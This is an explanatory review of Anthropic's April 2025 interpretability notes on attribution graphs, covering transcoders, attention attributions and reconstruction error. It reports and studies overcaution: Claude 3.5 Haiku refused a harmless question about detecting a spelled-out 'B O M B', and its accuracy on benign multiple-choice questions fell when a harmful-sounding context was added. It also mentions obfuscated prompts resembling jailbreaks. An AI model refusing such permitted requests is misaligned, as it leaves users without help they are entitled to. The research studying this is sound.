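# Anthropic's April 2025 circuits notes: the limits of attribution graphs and the work that followed

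## How attribution graphs work and what the April 2025 notes added

In April 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published two short research notes about a method for tracing how a language model arrives at its next word. The team had released the method a month earlier, along with a list of seven things it could not do. It produces a diagram called an attribution graph. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports on the largest of the listed limitations, which is that the graphs show which earlier words a model draws on but not why it draws on them. *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains three posts. In one, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a request that the model refused for reasons they could not find in the graph. In another, Chen and Josh Batson examine the ten most frequently active units underlying the graphs and find plausible meanings for six. The third,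 by Sam Zimmerman, gives career advice to people who want to enter the field.

Both notes are presented as something a colleague might sketch at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". They are written for readers who know two long papers from March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

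### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token code and the outputs of all earlier layers. Because layers only add to the stream, one can multiply layer 3's output weights by layer 12's input weights to find how strongly layer 12 reads what layer 3 wrote, without going through the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues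 call the result a virtual weight.

A transformer layer has an MLP layer and an attention layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token position separately, passing its vector through many artificial neurons. The attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head has two separable circuits. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit scores the available positions against the current one and turns the scores into an attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. With $x$ for the residual stream, the pattern is $A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$, and the OV circuit is the matrix product $W_O W_V$. The head's only nonlinearity is in computing $A$, so once $A$ is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of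 what it reads. Attribution graphs depend on this.

Most neurons in the MLP layers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes the layers hard to interpret one neuron at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers try to separate the concepts by training a sparse dictionary, a second network with far more units than the original, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is called a feature, and it often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a request for something harmful.

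In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition. They define a feature as a structure in the model's activations that both predicts a concept and helps cause the model to express it. By that definition, each unit in a dictionary is only a candidate feature until tests show that it meets both conditions.

### Replacing the MLP layers

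The best-known dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a model's activations at one point. It shows what the model represents there, but not how the model computes one representation from another. A transcoder is trained to approximate that computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

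The encoder at layer $\ell$ takes the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes the feature activations $a^{\ell}$:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone, so most features stay off. The decoders then rebuild the MLP output at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all the layers before it:

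$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder is computationally demanding. Barez and colleagues count $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices for $L$ layers, or 153 for the smaller model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, which has an MLP in 17 of its 18 layers. But a concept that the model keeps re-amplifying from layer to layer can appear as one feature, whereas a separate transcoder for each layer would give a chain of near copies.

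Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ and the rebuilt ones:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The other is a penalty on activity, summed over every feature $i$ in every layer:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

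Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, $c$ sets how sharply the penalty rises, and $\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \|$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. The tanh function flattens out, so a feature that is already strongly active adds little to the penalty when it grows stronger, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by the decoder length prevents the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoders to compensate. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

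The replacement model uses the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP output and runs attention as usual. Its activations tend to diverge from the original model's, because a small error at layer 5 changes the input to layer 6, and the error can grow in later layers.

For a given prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model once, record the error in each reconstruction at every layer and position, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. The denominators are the numbers a transformer divides the residual stream by before passing it to a layer. The resulting model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt.

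The match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is accurate. A CLT with every feature switched off would match too, because the error terms would supply all the MLP outputs. A match on one prompt also doesn't mean that both models computed the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

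Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators, and replacing the MLP neurons with features, makes the input to any feature a linear sum of contributions from earlier in the model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the same method on the open Qwen-3 models, with a separate transcoder for each layer. They point out that the contributions are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on where the model attends.

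### Drawing the graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two. When the signal stays at one token position and travels only through the residual stream, $w$ is the virtual weight: the match between what the source's decoders write and what the target's encoder looks for, the same on every prompt. When attention heads carry the signal, $w$ also includes their OV circuits, scaled by the frozen attention pattern, and that part varies with the prompt. Token and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their edges come straight from their vectors.

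In an invented example, a target feature has a threshold of 1 and three incoming edges. A source feature with activation 2 and connection weight 1.5 contributes 3, a token in the prompt contributes 1, and an error node contributes 1. The sum, called the pre-activation, is 5, which is above the threshold, so the feature fires at 5. A researcher can then trace the source feature's activation back through its own incoming edges. The error node has no incoming edges, so its contribution, a fifth of the pre-activation, remains unexplained.

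In this example, switching the source feature off should lower the target's pre-activation to 2, so the target should still fire, but more weakly. Flipping the source's activation to −2 would change its contribution to −3 and lower the pre-activation to −1, so the target should stop firing.

A full graph is too big to read. Around a hundred features are active at each position, and even short prompts can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the final output along all paths and, by default, keeps the top nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence. To make this estimate, it ignores the signs of the edges and rescales each node's inputs so that they add up to one. In the invented example, the source feature's share of the target's input would be 0.6. If the target supplied half of the input to the output token, the source's influence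 along that path would be 0.3.

The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers manually merge features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because every edge describes the local replacement model. To test it with an intervention, the researchers change the activation of a supernode's features, inject the altered output into the original model, and check whether later features and the predicted token shift as the graph implies.

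### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues introduce attribution graphs with a prompt about a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer model completed it with "DAG", which is a single token in its vocabulary.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. That supernode feeds features that promote a D in the right position in the acronym, and the features for the other two words do the same for A and G. These lead to features for saying "DA" plus one more letter, then to features for saying "DAG", and finally to the "DAG" token. Other features are active when the text is in the middle of an acronym, and they also promote the answer.

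When the researchers set the "Digital" features to the negative of their normal values, the features for the word's initial weakened, as expected from the graph. The "DA" features changed when the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on attention, which the graph can't show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

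### How often it works

The most quoted result in *Circuit Tracing* is that the 18-layer replacement model with the largest CLT, run without error terms, picks the same top next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of training text, leaving out the books. To filter out uninteresting cases, they kept only short passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text, which has many easy tokens. Barez and colleagues also caution that the model is small, that the passages resemble the CLT's own training data, and that comparing only the top token may miss differences among the next most likely tokens.

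For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their judgement of their own tool, and they admit that it is hard to quantify. The case studies they published come from the successes. In one, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Even in these cases, they write, their explanation captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

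The list of seven limits is in *Circuit Tracing*, not in the April notes, which take up only parts of it. *Progress on Attention* is about the attention problem, and the refusal in *Circuits Updates* is a case where reconstruction error hid the cause. In the order of the March paper, the limits are:

- Attention: the graphs take attention patterns as given and cannot explain how the model formed them.
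- Reconstruction error: whatever the CLT fails to rebuild enters the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace further back.
- Inactive features: a graph shows only the features that are on, although a feature that others have suppressed can decide the answer.
- Graph complexity: even after pruning, a graph takes considerable time and effort to understand.
- Level of abstraction: features often turn out narrower than the concept a researcher cares about.
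- Global circuits: the connections between features that hold across all prompts are mostly hard to make sense of.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the replacement model may produce the right activations by different means from the original.

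## Explaining why the model attends where it does

Given a short text that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and then breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies the name "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt, direct edges run from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output. The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was already in the text. This explains little, because the graph doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another.

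Older methods could already explain why much smaller models attend where they do. Even a two-layer transformer without MLP layers learns induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. In this example, the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graphs might count as a step backwards in explaining attention.

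The mechanism is harder to guess for multiple-choice questions than for induction. The team asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. In the graph, this answer traced back to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", but the model picks B over A and C through attention. The researchers found by hand three "correct answer" features that fire on the right option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They guessed that heads at the end of the prompt attend to the option where these features are active, but they couldn't check this with the graph.

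### Six questions and a stalled first attempt

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues broke the problem into six questions. They use "attention features" to mean units of attention that each do one job, much as an MLP feature represents one concept.

- Do attention features spread across several heads in a layer?
- Does where a feature attends go together with what it copies, so that one can study both at once?
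- How many dimensions does a feature use in the OV circuit?
- How many does it use in the QK circuit?
- Do attention features spread across layers?
- How does the model form its attention patterns?

Their first attempt would have answered most of these in one go. They trained an "attention replacement layer", with many more heads than the original, to reproduce the original layer's output. A penalty pushed each head towards simplicity:

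$$\left[\, \|W_{QK}\|_* \; \|W_{OV}\|_* \,\right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it serves as a proxy for the number of dimensions the matrix uses. Suppose the original layer implements several skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', predict 'mind'". In theory, penalising this norm correctly favours giving each rule its own head, while keeping a complicated induction mechanism together in one.

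Some heads in the new layer learned skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blame the training. The layer was hard to run efficiently with so many heads, there were many possible loss functions, and they had no clear metric for comparing versions. They still think the approach could work, but they turned to simpler experiments that each addressed part of the problem.

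### Features that move between positions

The most useful of these was the multitoken transcoder (MTC). An encoder computes feature activations $z_f(k)$ at each source position $k$. Each feature also has a "head loading vector", a list of weights $c_{f,h}$ that mixes the attention patterns $A^h$ of the original layer's heads into a pattern for that feature. The strength with which feature $f$ arrives at position $q$ is then

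$$z'_f(q) = \sum_k \left( \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^h_{qk} \right) z_f(k)$$

and a decoder turns the arriving features into a prediction of the layer's output. The team trained MTCs with 100,000 features on the 18-layer model. Many features had readable attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2's in a list of 1's. Induction features drew mainly on known induction heads.

To test whether features spread across heads, the researchers trained a version in which a single head had to carry each feature. It usually needed two to four times the L0 (the average number of features active per token) to reach the same error. Some gap was expected because this version was more restricted, so the gap's size is what matters. The single-head features also looked worse and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues say these results moved them moderately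 towards believing in "attention superposition", the idea that a layer represents more attention features than it has heads by spreading features over several heads.

The evidence for spreading across layers came from sparse autoencoders trained on the heads' value vectors, which hold what a head can copy from each position. The researchers trained one autoencoder on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both layers together. The joint autoencoder needed roughly half the L0 of the separate pair to reach the same normalised error.

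They also asked whether features that copy one thing, like skip-trigrams, form a separate family from features that copy many things, like induction, and it seems they don't. Separate families should give many small clusters and a few large ones when the features are grouped by their head loadings. The cluster sizes instead followed a smooth power law, both in the MTCs and in the two-layer autoencoder.

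The evidence that "where" and "what" go together is weaker. MTCs learn both jointly, and their features looked somewhat cleaner than ordinary autoencoder features sent through whichever head moved them most. In a second comparison, the team forced a single-head MTC to use features trained only to reconstruct activations. These features were much harder to interpret, and they gave somewhat better results when very few features were active but similar or substantially worse results elsewhere.

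Jermyn and colleagues also added autoencoder features for attention outputs to the attribution graphs. These features showed the layer and position at which attention acted, but a researcher could often have guessed them from the old graph. Like the MTCs, which reuse the original model's attention patterns, the features can't explain how those patterns arise.

### The puzzle of QK diagonalization

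For that, the team tried a method it calls QK diagonalization. Query vectors and key vectors go through separate encoders, and query feature $i$ may interact only with key feature $i$. In the simplest, rank-1 version, each pair multiplies two numbers, and the score is the sum over pairs:

$$s(q,k) = \sum_i f_i(q)\, g_i(k)$$

A softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern, and training pushes that pattern towards the original head's. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an earlier project from Lee Sharkey's stream in a research training programme, also applied sparse dictionaries to the QK circuit.

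Jermyn and colleagues could not reduce the normalised error to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, no matter how many features they added. Many of these were interpretable, including one for induction on surnames and another for syllables in words that start with C or K. The other features were mostly dead when the team trained on one head at a time. When it trained on all the heads in a layer, half of them raised the scores, half lowered them, and the effects cancelled out. This is odd because the training penalises active features, which should switch off useless ones. The researchers suspected that no reasonable number of rank-1 features can reproduce an attention pattern, and moved on to features of higher rank.

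### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Three months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They used residual stream features to break down the scores that the model's own heads compute, without a special dictionary for attention patterns. They call the result QK attributions.

Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is

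$$s(q,k) = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

A sparse autoencoder writes each residual stream vector as a sum of active features, a fixed bias $b$ and an error $e$:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + e_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are activations, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Putting these into the score and multiplying out gives

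$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j \left( v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j \right) + \text{terms involving } b,\ e_q \text{ or } e_k$$

The attention score is bilinear, meaning linear in the query and the key separately, so it can be written exactly as a sum of terms. Each term belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position.

In this invented example, the query position is the second "Aunt", the key position is "Sally", and each has two features. Each cell is the product of a query feature's activation, a key feature's activation, and the strength of their interaction.

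| Query feature (activation) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (1.5) | Key: "first name" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 |
| "sadness" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 |

The four pairs add up to 6. If the bias and error terms contribute 1, the score is 7, and most of it comes from the pair "Aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle". With 100 active features on each side there would be 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest first.

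But a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions, because the softmax normalizes across all of them. If "Sally" has one competitor with a score of 5, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the competitor's score rises to 8, "Sally" gets only 27%, although nothing in the table has changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for every position, including the negative ones, but they have to search through the results by hand to find which competing positions matter.

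If a text mentions several aunts, the model should presumably copy the most recent name, but Kamath and colleagues also leave open how it uses position to do so. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to position, so part of the attention score depends on information outside the residual stream. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* addresses this by keeping one fixed bilinear form even when attention includes position and bias terms.

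### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use QK attributions, a researcher first has to know which heads to look at. In the March graphs, an edge between two features sums over every route through the attention heads between them. If a signal can pass through any of eight heads or skip attention at each layer, it has $9^{10}$ routes across ten layers, or about 3.5 billion.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by "checkpointing": they put features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. Either MTCs or autoencoders on attention outputs would do the job, but with both of these the errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. The team therefore chose sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. The part of an edge that attention carries is then

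$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^T\, O_h V_h\, v_s \right) \cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features, $p_s$ and $p_t$ their positions, and $O_h V_h$ the OV circuit of head $h$. Each term is that head's "head loading", its share of the edge.

The new graphs explain more about attention than the March graphs did, but their attributions through the MLP layers may be hard to interpret, or may hold only very close to the prompt in question. This is because residual stream autoencoders, unlike transcoders, do not make the steps through those layers linear.

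### Aunts, multiple choice and bananas

These additions show that completing "Aunt Sally" takes two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends one token back to "Aunt", because "first name" features on the query side interact with "title preceding name" features on the key side. These heads copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Chris Olah of Anthropic described the general pattern in a July 2025 note. One head turns a feature X into "the previous token was X", and an induction head matches X at the query position with that new feature at the key position.

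To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the QK circuits of the chosen heads read them. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

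For the World War II question, the new graphs supported the guess from March. The heads that carry "B" to the end of the prompt attend to "correct answer" features by default, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team confirmed the mechanism by suppressing "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them on A or C. The origin of those features is less clear. They seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

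When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, a set of "concordance heads" attends from the colour to "banana", whereas a set of "discordance heads" does so when the colour in the question is red. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and the interaction between "red" and "banana" does the opposite. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the mechanism one might expect, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

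When the researchers turned a "yellow" feature down and a "red" one up on the query side of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one of the heads could also flip it. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, possibly because several checks have to pass before the model accepts an answer. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, again without clear signs that the model first computed the sum.

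### Testing the method on 129 questions

These are single prompts that the researchers picked. In November 2025, Purvi Goel and three colleagues at Anthropic used the method on a larger set of 129 two-option questions. Haiku got all of them right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer.

The researchers considered three explanations and were left with interference with attention. A "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side interacts with "harm detection" features on the key side and lowers the attention score. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random feature pairs. Another explanation was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct, but it mostly doesn't, since the "correct answer" feature was still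 more active on the right option in 93% of cases. The third was that the heads select the right option and a later layer flips it, which failed because the heads themselves often attended to the wrong option.

Turning down "refuse and redirect" brought accuracy back to 93%, and so did turning it down only on the query side of some middle-layer heads. This is stronger evidence than the earlier case studies provided, because one intervention worked across almost the whole set. But the account is incomplete. Turning down "harm detection" on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, while turning it up on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Reconstruction errors also interact with the refusal feature in ways the team hasn't worked out.

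The 48.1% score is close to the 50% that guessing between two options would give. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero, so the result fits the researchers' description of muddled attention better than it fits a strategy of giving wrong answers.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* challenges the idea that "correct answer" features explain multiple choice in general. It tests prompts where the options come before the question. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so it can't mark an option as correct before it processes the question. Yet some Llama 3 models did nearly as well on these prompts as on those with the question first. The 70-billion-parameter chat version scored 98.6% on easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In three pairings of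 model and subject, almost the same heads contributed to the answer in both formats.

So "correct answer" features can't be the only mechanism. It is harder to tell whether they are the main one when the question comes first because, as the post acknowledges, the same head could read different features in the two formats.

### What the heads do on other text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take that possibility seriously in *HeadVis*, which presents an interactive tool for looking at what a head does across a broad range of text. None of the top examples for Haiku's answer selection head were multiple-choice questions. The head also picks out relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue, using different features each time. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues'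 best guess is that the head does one general job, though they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

Another head clearly does several jobs. It compares newlines to measure line width, and it links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. A QK attribution can be right for one prompt without revealing the general rule. Attributions on single examples suggested that this head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, strong attention stopped after 1986.

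A third head suppresses attention between things that belong together. The researchers wrote 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, four of them correctly. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country's name to the wrong city than to any of the other four. On ordinary text the behaviour was much harder to recognise. In one passage the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", because an earlier head had written features for Zambia there.

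Luger and colleagues are also more cautious about attention superposition than the April note was, although Jermyn is an author of both works. They suspect that some features are spread over several heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The MTC results showed that mixing heads improves reconstruction, but they don't include a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are considered together.

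### Replacing attention as well

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University return to replacing the attention layer itself. They train a layer called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) to predict the original layer's output. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 heads instead of 32, with 128 active per token. Each head writes in a single direction, so it acts much like a feature.

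On "36+62=", three of these heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three. He and colleagues report that about a quarter of the units they learned spread across several of the original heads, further indirect evidence for attention superposition. Their 2026 conference version adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens, and a toy transformer that they made sparse throughout.

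Lorsa still has the difficulty that stopped QK diagonalization. Performance dropped significantly when He and colleagues gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions, so they kept the original number and made groups of heads share them. This supports the suspicion that rank-1 features are too simple for QK circuits. A Lorsa head's output is easy to read, but the computation that determines where it attends is still complicated. Luger and colleagues add that one-directional outputs split a broad behaviour such as copying into many small pieces.

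A different approach is to look for a few meaningful dimensions inside the existing QK circuits. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how queries and keys vary together when one feature changes and everything else stays the same. In language models, the method found subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together.

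Researchers outside Anthropic can now make graphs that include attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia, an open interpretability platform, could generate them for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs combine transcoders for the MLP layers with Lorsa heads for attention, and for each Lorsa head they list the query and key features that contributed most to its score. Some researchers still use graphs with frozen attention, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* from the same month.

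## What the features miss: errors, inactive features and the choice of dictionary

Every attribution graph depends on a dictionary of features, whether or not it explains attention. Three of the limits on the March list come from that dictionary: reconstruction error, inactive features and the level of abstraction.

### How much the transcoders leave out

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, at an L0 (average number of active features per token) of 88. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. The error was almost twice as high for the more capable model, even though its dictionary was three times as large and used more than twice as many features per token.

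These averages don't show how much the errors matter for a particular output. For that, the team uses two scores between 0 and 1, both based on the influence estimates that guide pruning. The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than from error nodes, and averages it so that influential nodes count for more:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n I_n\,(1-\epsilon_n)}{\sum_n I_n}$$

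Here $I_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the output, and $\epsilon_n$ is the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and measures the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error node.

In an invented graph, the output gets all its input from feature T. T gets 60% of its input from feature S, 20% from a token and 20% from an error node. S gets half of its input from tokens and half from an error node. The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The completeness score weights each node by its influence on the output, which is 1 for T and the output itself and 0.6 for S, so it is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 2.6, or about 0.81. Completeness is high because most of the weighted input to these nodes comes from features or tokens, but half of the output's input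 still traces back to error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues show a graph, built with cross-layer transcoders, that has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. Across their test prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

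Researchers can now get high scores with open tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explained only 70–80% of the variance in what they reconstructed, so a high score on these graphs doesn't mean the reconstruction is close. Both models are also much smaller than Haiku.

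On some prompts, error nodes dominate the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They weren't surprised, because the text is unlike most of the CLT's training data.

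### A refusal with no visible cause

The case Chen and Lindsey describe in Anthropic's April note is more puzzling, because much of the graph was readable. Their prompt spelled out "B O M B", asked Haiku to put the letters together, and asked how to make one. Haiku refused. The graph seemed to show a familiar sequence in which the model assembles the word "bomb", which activates features for weapons, then for harmful requests, then for refusing.

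The researchers found no features specific to making a bomb. In the March case studies, Haiku had refused only once it recognised that the request was about making one. Here the word "make" had little influence, which suggested that replacing it would change little. Chen and Lindsey replaced it with "detect", and Haiku still refused, saying that it did not give advice about "creating explosives or weapons". It even refused the question "How do I detect a B O M B?", although it answered when "bomb" was spelled normally.

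Hiding the word doesn't always have this effect. When the prompt gave the word as the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", Haiku decoded it and explained how to detect a bomb. Chen and Lindsey had expected the spaced-out letters to make the model more likely to comply, and they noticed the opposite effect only because the graph looked wrong.

They then drew a second graph, for the word "creating" in Haiku's refusal of the harmless request. It indicated that the model had combined the idea of a bomb with the need to name something it would refuse to do. Interventions supported this. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their normal activation, and Haiku instead refused to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups". When they suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence continued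 with "bomb detection", which the user had asked about.

This explains how Haiku worded its refusal once it had begun, but not why it began to refuse. A "bomb" feature promotes the harmful-request features, but it is more active on the ordinary question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answers. The other inputs to the early harmful-request features are mostly error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training. They looked for direct evidence, such as a feature for obscured text, but found none.

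Even readable features could be misinterpreted. Some features in these graphs seemed to be about making bombs only because the public texts used to illustrate them were too narrow. One responded more strongly to the username "@Ovo bombayrocks" than to any of its published examples.

### What the errors contain

If the errors were only concepts that the dictionary had not yet learned, a larger dictionary would eventually remove them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this holds for sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the autoencoder's error. If such a map works, the autoencoder is failing to capture whole directions that are present in the activations. The map predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

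Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the errors. Those trained on the nonlinear half reconstructed it less accurately, and learned less interpretable features, than those trained on the linear half. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew with the number of active features held fixed. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

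This would explain the diminishing returns from adding features, which reduces the linear part of the error but leaves the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size. Optimising the choice of features separately for each input barely reduced the nonlinear part, while using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more. CLTs may differ, however, because they predict what an MLP layer computes rather than reconstructing its activations.

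*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) starts from the more hopeful hypothesis that a significant part of the error consists of linear features the autoencoder missed, and proposes autoencoders specialised in one domain.

### Features that are off

A feature can matter because it is inactive. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1, and one source contributes +4 while another contributes −6. The sum is −2, so the feature stays off, and the graph omits it along with the edges from both sources. Without the −6, the feature would have activated at 4 and might have changed the answer.

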